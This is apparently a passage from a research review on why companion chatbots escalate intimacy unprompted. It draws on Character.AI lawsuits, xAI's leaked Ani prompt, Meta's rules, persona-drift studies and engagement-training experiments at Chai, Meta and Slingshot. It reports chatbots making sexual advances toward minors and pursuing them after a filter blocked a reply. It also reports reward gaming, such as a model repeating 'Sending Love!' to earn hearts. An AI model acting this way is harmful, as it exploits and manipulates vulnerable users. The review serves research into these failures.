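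Even that count would not give the initiation rate for ordinary use. Researchers kept a character for the longer conversations if it offered ideas, suggested topics and showed curiosity about the user. The first round took 12.5 hours, about a quarter of the testing time, and the rest went to characters chosen partly because they seemed ready to take the lead. The personas also invited certain subjects, since one child was curious about romance and another wanted a girlfriend. The report also quotes a few characters, including two celebrities, that are missing from its list of the 50, so it is not entirely clear which conversations the totals cover.

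The test is more informative about messages sent to bring users back. When researchers took a break, many characters sent messages prompting them to return. One complained of growing impatient. Another, called "Your Homework Helper", offered to send jokes that reminded it of the user. A jealous or romantic persona can't explain that message. Character.AI's software controls whether a character may contact someone who has left, so the company had at least chosen to allow such messages, even if the model generated the words.

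Character.AI's filter blocked some of the characters' replies in these conversations. After one block, the character urged the tester to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private. ParentsTogether Action suggests this raises the question of whether the model's training data included predatory conversations. The transcript can't settle that, because a model could also learn to suggest going somewhere private from ordinary fiction. The exchange does show a limit of filtering, because blocking one reply did not stop the character from pursuing the same aim in the next. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* points out that a public bankruptcy filing now quotes this conversation, but the filing adds no independent evidence.

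Torney (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the nonprofit Common Sense Media, described similar tests of leading platforms, run with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab using accounts modelled on teenagers. The Wall Street Journal also tested Meta's chatbots and, according to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*, caught them in sexual role-play with accounts labelled as underage. According to *Parents Group Issues Urgent Warning*, which describes an advisory from ParentsTogether Action, the newspaper found that the chatbots would take part in such conversations and "sometimes escalate" them. This rightly distinguishes escalating from taking part, but doesn't specify how often the chatbots escalated.

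Character.AI told the Washington Post that users had created the two celebrity characters and that it had removed them. In late 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes the company calling these "extraordinary steps" and in many respects "more conservative than our peers". The ParentsTogether test predates that change, so it describes a version of the product that teenagers are no longer supposed to have.

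### Lawsuits against Character.AI

Court filings can include real children's chats, which neither the interviews nor the tests provide. But the plaintiffs' lawyers choose the excerpts, and their claims about the chats remain allegations unless a court rules on them.

In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the case was settled and dismissed in October 2026. No trial tested whether the chatbot had led the relationship or followed the boy's lead.

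Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls this the first chatbot-harm case from a US state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Character.AI exposed children and other consumers to "unwanted sexual remarks or advances". It cites a 2025 risk assessment by Common Sense Media for that phrase, so the allegation rests on an advocacy group's testing rather than on the state's own reading of users' chats. The complaint does describe some real chats, but the public version redacts much of their content.

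Kentucky also cites a December 2025 report by the television programme 60 Minutes about Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide and whose parents are suing Character.AI. According to Kentucky's summary, between 10 and 20 chatbots initiated chats with her, many of them sexually explicit. If that is accurate, the behaviour was not confined to one badly written character. However, it is unclear from the summary what "initiated" means. A character can send the first message in a chat without making the first advance, and only the full logs would show who did. The company declined an interview with the programme and said it had "always prioritized safety for all users".

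The lawsuits, tests and press coverage are also less independent than they look. Kentucky relies on Common Sense Media and 60 Minutes, and the states' bankruptcy filings quote advocacy groups' test chats. Counting each document as a new report of the behaviour would count some conversations several times.

### The bankruptcy and the chat logs

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The filing is not an admission that the allegations are true. It has put the company's chat logs up for sale, and those logs could show whether the chatbot or the user made the first advance.

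Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) quotes California's attorney general, who says the sale would cover chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. He says the histories include chats "in which AI characters drew children and adults into explicit sexual conversations". The word "drew" implies that the characters took the lead, though this is his description rather than a court's finding. Researchers could check it against the complete logs. They could also calculate initiation and persistence rates for ordinary users, which nobody can do from interviews, test accounts or excerpts in a complaint.

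The company's other records could help identify the cause. Jones reports that Character.AI trains its models on people's chats, and that it told its proposed buyer it kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from. If those chats included the characters' own advances, later models could have learned to imitate them, even if nobody rewarded flirtation. A researcher with both sets of records could compare models trained on more and fewer of these chats.

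That research may never happen, because attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose selling the chats on the planned terms. They have asked the court to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it, citing earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. The privacy argument is strong, since users confided in the characters without expecting a stranger to buy the conversations. But deleting the logs and models would destroy the best evidence of what the chatbots did and why.

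Character.ai chose a buyer at auction in early December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app and its models, and says the new owner is committed to its safety standards. The News International reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) that the states were still objecting ahead of a court hearing later that month.

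## Evidence on persona instructions and role-play training data

Persona instructions and imitation of role-play training data could each lead a chatbot to escalate intimacy without any reward for doing so. Companies rarely publish their instructions or training data, so most of the evidence comes from leaks and experiments on models that researchers can download.

### Ani's prompt

The clearest known instruction to escalate intimacy is in the prompt for Ani, an animated companion that Elon Musk's xAI added to its Grok app in July 2025. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website exposed the prompts for Ani and several other characters. A blog post, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, reproduces what appears to be the full text of Ani's prompt.

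The prompt casts the model as Ani, the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a codependent relationship, who is possessive and "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". The instruction to "Be explicit and initiate most of the time" is close to a direct order for a high initiation rate. Ani is also instructed to avoid asking whether users are comfortable with a subject, because asking "feels unnatural", and this removes a check that might have prevented an unwelcome advance. The prompt has no instructions for when a user turns down an advance, but it does instruct Ani to meet rudeness with coldness or swearing, and a model could easily mistake a blunt refusal for rudeness.

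Even this prompt depends partly on imitation. It encourages Ani to "go full Literotica", a reference to a website for erotic stories, and a model could follow that instruction only if it had learned what such stories are like.

Ani also has a relationship score. Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, a fan-style guide, lists a lingerie outfit that unlocks at level 5, though the user still has to ask for it. CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani*, a software vendor's blog and a weak source, gives the score a range of -10 to +15. The posted prompt doesn't mention a score, so other software presumably keeps it. In the post's English text, Ani answers in a "happy, curious voice", while in the Chinese text below it she answers softly because the user is starting to notice her. The app may have swapped such lines as the score rose, or the blogger may have combined two versions of the prompt.

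MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* reported that Ani becomes fully explicit after a certain level of engagement, but the posted prompt has no such condition. If the app works that way, a user could trigger sexual escalation just by being friendly for long enough.

xAI does not appear to have commented on the prompt. Since the company asked for this behaviour, Ani's advances are not specification gaming. Many of them are not unprompted either, because someone who opens a companion sold as a girlfriend has invited some flirting, though probably not jealous swearing. And the prompt shows only what xAI wanted. Nobody has published a count of how often Ani makes the first move, or of how much that changes when the line about initiating is gone.

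### Meta's rules on romantic chat

A company can also allow a chatbot to engage in romantic conversation without instructing it to. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to the Reuters story carried by Global News. In a letter to Meta, US Senator Markey (2025) quoted a rule from the document that made it acceptable to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual".

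Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. The company said that, after receiving questions from Reuters, it removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and role-play romantically with children. The Decoder (2025) reports that Meta later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers.

Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes Reuters' description of the document as a guide for staff and contractors "building and training" Meta's AI products. This matters for the cause because a contractor who judges replies by such a rule has no reason to mark a romantic one down. If other annotators pick whichever reply is more engaging, as Meta's did for its character chats, nothing discourages romance that people find engaging.

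Meta's rules permit chatbots to "engage" a child in romantic conversation but don't instruct them to. "Engage" could mean starting such a conversation or going along with one, and the published extracts don't make clear which. The rules therefore better explain why nobody at Meta stopped the behaviour than why it began.

### Characters written by other users

On Character.AI, another user usually writes a character's instructions. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the text behind 5.76 million of the site's characters. A creator must supply a name and a greeting, and can add a description and a definition. The site feeds all of this to the language model, and a new chat usually opens with the greeting.

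The researchers then studied 1,468 of the most popular English-language characters and a random sample of 1,000.

| What the creator's text sets up | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| An imbalance of power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as jealousy or obsession | 18% | 9% |

One creator described a character as "Clingy. Likes holding you close. Flirty, especially with you. Obsessive." Users have exchanged 38 million messages with it. If a user finds the character through a search, skips the description, types "hello" and gets an embrace in reply, the model is following the creator's instructions, but the embrace will look unprompted to that user. The romantic intent behind some characters is harder to recognize, because their creators presented them as relatives or other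 non-romantic figures and then added suggestive details.

The greeting also complicates counts of advances. If the greeting is flirtatious, the chatbot has made the first advance in the log before the model has generated any text. A count of initiations should therefore exclude greetings or list them separately. Users also learn from the greeting what kind of character this is, so someone who flirts back has invited more flirting.

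Kieserman and colleagues read character descriptions, not chats, so they can't show that characters written as lovers make more advances. They also read 2,078 Reddit posts by users, some of which complain of sudden romance. One user complimented a character once and it proposed marriage. The creator's instructions could explain that if the character was a love interest, but such instructions are a poor explanation for the flirting that other users reported in "wholesome" family role-plays. One user guessed that the model had learned from fan fiction with dubious consent. Some creators put disclaimers in their greetings because they could not fully control what their characters said, which also suggests that some of the behavior came from the model. Complaints of too little sexual content were far more common than complaints of too much.

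To separate the creator's influence from the model's, researchers need both each chat and the text that defines its character. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analysed 98 Character.AI conversations donated by users, but the files did not include the character settings, so their results are averages over personas they could not see.

### AI Dungeon and Bing

Two older cases led people to suspect that training text caused this behaviour long before anyone studied it in companion apps. The first is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game launched by Latitude in 2019, in which the player types an action and a language model continues the story. Latitude's founder, Nick Walton, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 on interactive stories that amateurs had posted to a website, and the game later moved to GPT-3. In 2021 Latitude added a filter after OpenAI found that some players were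 generating sexual content involving minors. Players objected that the game sometimes introduced sexual material itself, and pointed out that the fine-tuning stories contained plenty of it.

Imitation of the amateur stories is a natural explanation, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 had already learned from a great deal of web text, and players' own adventures could also influence the game. Latitude did not publish a comparison of the models with and without the amateur stories, so their contribution is unknown.

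In February 2023, New York Times reporter Kevin Roose spent about two hours talking to the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. He asked about its rules and its hidden "shadow self". It called itself Sydney, said it loved him and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. When he tried to change the subject, it helped him choose a garden rake, then went back to saying it loved him. The chatbot escalated intimacy unprompted and persisted, even though it was part of a search tool and had not been sold as a companion.

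The chatbot's instructions, which users had already extracted, called for engaging replies but not for romance, so they probably didn't cause the declaration of love. A sales motive also makes little sense, since the chatbot was part of a free search engine and the user was a married journalist. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that he didn't know why it had happened. The company said that very long chats could confuse the model, and within days it limited conversations to five turns. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, but it has never described the fine-tuning in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the declaration came from preference tuning, from stories about machines that fall in love, or from both.

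### Drift from the assistant character

Microsoft's explanation that long chats lead a model astray resembles what researchers now call persona drift, in which a model moves away from its intended character during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift inside three downloadable models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers first had each model play 275 characters, such as an editor and a ghost, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. They then subtracted the average activations for all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary assistant behaviour. They called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how much the model resembles its usual assistant self at that moment.

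Next, other AI models played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long and without a persona prompt. The three models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted well away from it when users talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature, as Roose had with Bing. For Gemma, "romantic" is one of the characters furthest from the assistant.

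These results favour imitation over instruction, because the models changed character without a prompt telling them to. The characters probably come from the original training text. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main directions in the base version of Gemma, which developers had not yet trained to be an assistant. But they did not count romantic advances, and a model can leave its assistant character without flirting.

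In Anthropic's summary of the research, Llama gradually positioned itself as a simulated user's romantic companion after the user had voiced a growing attachment, so it was mostly returning affection. A conversation with Qwen comes nearer to unprompted escalation. A user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience confided in Qwen, which promised to be there "always" and later, once the user had given up on other people, "forever". When the researchers replayed the Llama and Qwen conversations while holding the activations near the assistant end, both models remained sympathetic but suggested contact with other people. The user's messages were the same, so the shift in internal character affected the replies.

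The length of the chat may matter less than the word "drift" implies. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. A single emotional message can apparently shift a model a long way, even early in the chat.

Instructions can also lose their effect as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews experiments in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and others in which they gradually stopped following limits set by users and returned to their default behaviour. One suggested reason is that the instructions make up a shrinking share of the text the model is reading. A user's "no flirting" could lose its effect in this way, and the chatbot would then persist even without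 being rewarded for it. An instruction to initiate intimacy should also weaken unless the app keeps repeating it, so if advances become more frequent late in a long chat, the persona prompt is unlikely to be the whole cause.

*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations on long coding sessions and found that models across families drifted from their intended character. A single reminder of that character largely restored it, but compressing the conversation history did not reliably do so. Coding differs greatly from romantic conversation, but the compression result points to a risk for companion apps that condense old chats into a memory, because the summary may carry the drift into the next session.

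Long conversations don't push every model towards intimacy. Chu and colleagues also studied 110 people who talked every week for four weeks to GPT-4.1, which was given only a minimal prompt. Over those weeks, the model became more likely to set boundaries or refer users elsewhere when they described inner distress.

In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) found large differences between companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4 played the users in 800 conversations with eight models, and most of these users grew steadily more attached to the chatbot. In the conversations where these users pushed hardest, the attachment scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast rose by about 0.3 points per turn on a scale from 0 to 3, while the scores of two Claude models fell slightly. Larger and smaller models from the same company behaved alike. Singh and colleagues suggest that training after the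 base model, rather than size, explains the differences. This is plausible, but models from one company may also share much of their original training text.

Claude Sonnet 4 was also the main judge, which could have favoured the Claude models. A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order but found much smaller gaps between them. The attachment score averages how warmly a model received affection with how often it expressed emotion unprompted, so it is not an initiation rate.

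### Separating instruction from learned tendency

Several experiments go part of the way towards separating an instruction's effect from the model's own habits.

Lai (2025), in *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, gave four models the same 20 sexual or romantic requests, most of which asked the model to play a girlfriend called Amy. Lai scored each reply from 0 (a refusal) to 4 (a description of sexual activity). Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 requests. On one mildly suggestive request, GPT-4o scored 1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 4. The effect of a persona instruction therefore depends heavily on the model's training. Gemini and DeepSeek also went further than the request did, and their training must be part of the reason, because the other two models received the same prompt and did not. However, this is only one prompt, and the user had asked for a girlfriend.

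*Beware of Your Po!* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning them to play a particular character. Across 95 characters, the average role-playing score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, while the safety score fell from 98.46 to 74.78. Role-play training can evidently weaken a model's restraints unintentionally. However, the safety test consisted of harmful requests, so the lower score means that the models complied more often. The test did not measure whether they made more advances. Chai, which fine-tuned its model on novels, could have counted the model's advances before and after that training.

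In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the activations of Llama 3.1 70B without changing the prompt or the underlying model. They made five versions, from cold and formal to eager for a relationship, and 297 people confirmed that the behaviour changed in even steps. One model can therefore produce the whole range. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a 10-point scale. Their measure includes humour and claims of personal experience as well as warmth. Stronger preference tuning, new training text or a deliberate choice to make assistants friendlier could have caused the rise.

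Combining these designs would separate the causes. Researchers would test one model before and after preference tuning, each time with and without a romantic persona. A simulated user would chat about ordinary things and refuse any advance. The table gives made-up results for how many conversations in every 100 include an advance by the chatbot.

| | No persona | Romantic persona |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 2 | 20 |
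| After preference tuning | 6 | 50 |

The full table shows that preference tuning more than doubled the persona's effect. A company that tested only its finished product would miss this, because it would see advances drop from 50 to 6 when it removed the persona and might blame the persona. Imitation alone would account for the 2 in the top left corner.

A base model with no persona instructions is the hardest case to measure. It has not learned to take turns in a conversation, so researchers have to give it the start of a transcript to continue, and a transcript that reads like the opening of a love story is already a kind of persona. They would need to try several neutral openings.

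No one appears to have published this test for intimacy. It would be inexpensive, since telling a rate of 2% from one of 6% takes roughly 370 conversations in each cell, or about 1,500 in all, less than twice what Singh and colleagues ran. Google has released both base and finished versions of Gemma 2, so researchers could start without any company's help. However, only companies such as Replika and Character.AI could run the test on the models their customers used.

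## Live experiments that trained chatbots for engagement

Companies can test engagement training by giving some users a chatbot trained to hold their attention, leaving the rest with the old one, and comparing what the two groups do. Outsiders can't run this experiment, but Chai Research, Meta and Slingshot AI, a mental health company, have all published theirs. The results show that training a chatbot for engagement does increase it, but not whether it causes sexual advances, because none of the companies reported counting them. The papers do describe the training objectives in enough detail to work out which unwelcome behaviour each one might reward.

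### Chai's system

On Chai's app, people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine and colleagues took a version of GPT-J they had trained on fiction and added best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks one of four drafts. They trained the reward model on what users did after each of the chatbot's earlier replies.

Chai drew the reward model's training data from 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. For each reply, Chai had recorded how many more messages the user sent, whether the user asked for a new version, and any star rating. Using these records was much cheaper than paying people to compare replies. In its best configuration, the reward model read only the last 256 tokens of a conversation, or about 190 words, so a user's refusal of an advance before that point could not affect the score.

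Irvine and colleagues relied mainly on three measures:

- Mean conversation length is the number of messages users send, divided by the number of conversations.
- Retry rate is the share of the chatbot's replies that users asked it to regenerate at least once.
- Day-30 retention is the share of users who chat on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

The average conversation length is calculated only from conversations of up to 100 messages, because a few very long ones would make it unstable. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500. The cap leaves out the conversations that most resemble a long relationship.

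To test a reward model, the team randomly assigned users to a chatbot with or without it and compared conversation lengths over at least 12 hours. The most successful reward models went on to a 30-day retention test with at least 10,000 new users in each group.

### What the continuation label rewards

Chai's main training label treats a reply as good if the user kept talking. Suppose a conversation has N turns, each made up of a user message and a reply. After reply number i, the user sends N − i more messages. The continuation label y is then:

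y = 1 if N − i ≥ K, and y = 0 otherwise.

A reply counts as good if at least K more messages follow it. With K = 1, only the last reply in a conversation counts as bad, and with K = 2, the last two do. Irvine and colleagues found that K = 2 worked better than K = 1 and that raising K further did not help.

An unwelcome advance can score well because a reply of "stop" also counts as continuing. In an invented example, a chatbot makes an advance to 100 users. Thirty welcome it, 50 reply "stop" and 20 close the app. With K = 1, the advance scores 80%, because 80 users replied. A neutral message that 70 of them would have answered scores 70%. A reward model trained on these results would learn to score the advance higher, although 70 of the 100 users did not want it.

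Best-of-N selection would then make advances more common. If one draft in ten contains an advance and the reward model always scores advances highest, an app that picks the best of four drafts sends an advance in 34% of its replies (1 − 0.9⁴).

Raising K to 2 helps only if the people who object leave soon afterwards. Suppose 60 of 100 people send a second message after the neutral reply, giving it a score of 60%. If 30 of the 50 objectors leave after typing "stop", the advance scores 50%, which is lower than the neutral reply. But if the chatbot apologises and 40 of the 50 carry on, the advance scores 70%, which is higher. An effective apology after an advance could therefore train the reward model to favour advances.

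Chai also tried a retry label, which counts a reply as bad if the user regenerated it and good otherwise. The table applies both labels to the same example, on the assumption that five people regenerate the neutral reply and that people who regenerate a reply keep chatting.

| Label (K = 1) | Advance, if all 50 objectors type "stop" | Advance, if 40 of the 50 regenerate it instead | Neutral reply |
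|---|---|---|---|
| User continued | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| User did not regenerate | 100% | 60% | 95% |
| Both | 80% | 40% | 65% |

The retry label works only if people use the retry button. Someone who types "stop" or closes the app hasn't regenerated the reply, so the advance in the first column gets a perfect score. If most people who object do use the button, the neutral reply scores higher than the advance under either label that counts retries. The app would then send an advance only when all four drafts contained one, or about once in 10,000 replies (0.1⁴). With the same chat model, the app could send advances in a third of its replies or almost never, depending on the label and on how annoyed users usually react.

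Star ratings would record the objections more directly. Chai asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. If the 30 people who welcomed the advance gave it four stars and the 50 objectors gave it one, 38% of the advance's ratings would be four stars, compared with an average of 84% on the app. Ratings would still miss the 20 people who left. They can also mislead if people who want romance do most of the rating, as may have happened with Replika's upvotes.

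A real reward model also takes the conversation as input, so it could learn to score an advance higher in a love scene than in a chat about homework. How well Chai's model learned this is unknown. Irvine and colleagues released the conversations and the labels, so researchers could find the replies that contain advances and calculate how they scored under each label. That would replace the invented numbers with real ones without a new experiment on users.

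### Longer conversations and returning users

With 12 million training examples, the continuation label raised average conversation length by 51%, compared with 21% for the retry label. Irvine and colleagues give a headline figure of up to 70%, but the largest gain in their detailed results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chat model.

More optimisation produced bigger gains. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, with no sign of levelling off at 24 million examples. Drafting 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by another 14%, though Chai kept to four because of the cost and the delay.

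The 30-day test is more revealing because it measured how three reward models changed both conversation length and retention, relative to having no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

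The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. The one trained on the retry label barely lengthened conversations but had twice the effect on retention. The gap in retention is very uncertain, since it is only about twice its margin of error. If the gap is real, some replies kept people typing without making them want to come back. An unwelcome advance could have that effect, but so could an argument or a confusing answer. Irvine and colleagues did not report what the winning replies contained.

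The continuation label alone was therefore a weak proxy for whether users would return. Longer conversations may still have benefited Chai, because non-paying users could send only 70 messages a day and a longer chat brought them closer to that limit.

Chai continued to judge its chatbots mainly by user behaviour. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) uses retention and engagement as its two main measures, and calls user-interaction statistics "a meaningful and aligned measure" of a chatbot's quality. That description is too generous, because such measures can count a user saying "stop" as a sign of interest.

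### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta's engineers paid much more attention to what their chatbot wrote. Nie and colleagues describe seven versions that Meta tested before the public launch in July 2024 and eight that it released afterwards. For each release, Meta typically sent 10% of traffic to the new model and another 10% to the existing one, then compared the two groups over seven days.

The engineers tracked two measures of engagement. Breadth is roughly the share of days on which the average user engages with the chatbot. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at all, probably counted in messages sent. Version 14 raised breadth the most, by 8.8%, and version 13 raised depth the most, by 19.4%. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight released versions improved on both measures, but their figures show this for only six. Breadth fell slightly with version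 8, within the margin of error, and depth fell with version 12.

Most of the reward came from the model that predicts annotators' choices. If it gives two replies scores of a and b, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b)). A reply that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% predicted chance of being preferred. Annotators often judged replies in someone else's conversation. An advance that is unpleasant to receive can be entertaining to read, so annotators might prefer replies that the user would not have wanted.

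Meta also trained models to predict users' own reactions, including whether they would continue the conversation, but decided these models were too easy to game to use in reinforcement learning. People tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and "good night" are common. The balance of positive and negative reactions also varied by type of conversation, such as romantic role-play, so a model could predict a reaction by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the reply. Nie and colleagues don't specify whether romance got more positive reactions than other conversations, but if it did, a chatbot could raise its score by turning an ordinary chat romantic.

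Meta's engineers still used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up to help choose replies for the fine-tuning data, so a version of the continuation label had some influence on the model.

### Meta's safeguards and what they measured

After version 12 scored well with the reward model and badly with users, Meta's engineers decided that a new model's replies should beat the previous version's in no more than 65% of the reward model's comparisons, and ideally about 60%. A higher win rate suggests that the chatbot has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Version 14 exceeded the limit, at 68.1% (64.0% with a second reward model), yet had the largest gain in breadth. A clearer warning about version 12 was the gap between its win rates on users' conversations (70.7%) and on internal ones (43.7%).

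The engineers also tracked stylistic features such as emojis, lists and phrases like "I feel like". They compared how often each appeared in preferred and rejected replies, then checked whether training made it more common. The same method would work for romantic advances if someone wrote a classifier to detect them.

Nie and colleagues report about a dozen characteristics of the replies, including length, needless refusals, preachy tone and positive sentiment, which rose from 47% of replies in version 1 to 63% in version 8. None of these measures covers intimacy or whether the user wanted it. Safety classifiers blocked some replies, but an advance can be unwelcome without breaking a safety rule.

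The closest thing to such a measure is the rate at which replies broke the character's instructions. That rate fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8. On a broader set of test conversations, it fell less, from about 27% to 16% over the whole project. A flirtatious reply might count as a violation if the character was written as a strict teacher, but it would not if the character was written as a lover, even if the user had just asked the character to stop.

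Meta already sorted conversations by the user's purpose. When its engineers selected training conversations with low reward scores, role-play and romantic ones appeared four times as often as they should have, because longer conversations tended to score lower, so the engineers changed the selection method. Meta could have used the same sorting to measure how often conversations became romantic, and then used a classifier to check whether the user or the chatbot initiated the romance.

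The paper contains evidence that one kind of unrequested behaviour increased engagement. In version 10, the chatbot began sending pictures when it predicted they would enrich the conversation. Nie and colleagues call this the main driver of that version's engagement gains, which included a 2.1% rise in breadth. A picture example entered the training data only if annotators agreed that the moment was right for a picture. The paper doesn't describe a similar check on the timing of flirtation.

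### Heart reactions and warmer chatbots

The closest live evidence that training on users' reactions can make a chatbot more affectionate comes from Meta's general assistant. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. About 0.1% of messages received a heart, often in conversations about bonding with the AI or in friendly goodbyes.

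The team trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the heart prediction had, then gave them to randomly chosen users. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The most visible change in the replies was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began to repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". This is a clear case of specification gaming, because people send hearts when a good conversation ends, and the model learned to produce the ending without having a good conversation first.

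"Sending Love!" is much milder than a sexual advance, but it is affection that the user did not ask for, and the chatbot learned it from the reward. What a chatbot learns also depends heavily on the choice of signal. A chatbot trained on hearts learns to say goodbye too often. Under Chai's continuation label, even a successful goodbye counts as a failure because the user leaves, so a chatbot trained on that label has an incentive to avoid goodbyes altogether.

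Han and colleagues also found that the heart and safety rewards conflicted, partly because people rarely react warmly to a refusal. The same bias could make a chatbot less likely to turn down a user's romantic overture, though it would be a weaker explanation for why a chatbot starts a romance itself.

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warmer manner increases use. For 18 days, 9,586 new users of an assistant called Agnes AI were randomly given one of two personas built on the same underlying model. One was warm, empathetic and engaging, and the other was concise and neutral. People with the warm persona exchanged 24.2% more rounds of messages and started 8.1% more sessions.

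The effect was strongest among people who came to socialise. After their first session, those with the warm persona returned for 49.4% more sessions than those with the neutral one. People who came to complete a task showed no significant difference in their first session.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a company that trains a chatbot for engagement may make it more affectionate without intending to, because warmth increases use and training on users' reactions can increase warmth. Neither experiment tested what happens when the affection becomes romantic or the user objects. The warm persona was also designed to be more engaging in general, so warmth alone may not account for the whole increase in use.

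### Ash, a chatbot tested on 22 user behaviours

Slingshot AI's experiments on Ash, its mental health chatbot, recorded much more about how users responded. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to predict what users would do after each reply. The model predicted whether users would end the session, whether they would return on later days, and whether they would show any of 22 behaviours that other language models identified in users' messages, such as gaining an insight, thanking the chatbot or complaining about it.

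The team then combined 26 of these predictions into one score. Predicting that the user would thank the chatbot or return later raised the score, while predicting that the user would complain or try to change the subject lowered it. A user typing "stop" should therefore usually count against the reply, which corrects the worst fault in Chai's label.

Before releasing anything, Zhu and colleagues tried simpler objectives on simulated users. Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95% of the combined score's gain in predicted retention, but simulated users wrote shorter messages and seemed to confide less. Rewarding longer user messages produced more distress and brooding. The team did not test these versions on real users because of the risk to vulnerable people, so these failures have not been confirmed outside simulation.

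They did release a model trained on the combined score and compared it with the existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. With the new model, the share of people who returned the next day was 2.15 percentage points higher, and the share who returned within a week was 2.60 points higher. Sessions were 19% shorter. This supports the suspicion, raised by Chai's results, that a chatbot can bring people back without making each conversation longer.

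Complaints stayed at about 0.8% of exchanges, while messages of appreciation, a category that includes affection for the chatbot, rose from 2.5% to 3.2%. These results are reassuring, but all 22 behaviours measured were the user's. If Ash became too intimate and the user reluctantly went along, the measures might not change. Detecting this would require examining Ash's messages as well.

Slingshot has also optimised Ash's system prompt. AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed new versions, which the company tested on users for about 48 hours at a time (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026, *SAGE*). After eight rounds, next-day retention had risen by an estimated 13.2%. Clinicians reviewed the proposed prompts, and the company excluded any that did worse on its tests for safety or sycophancy.

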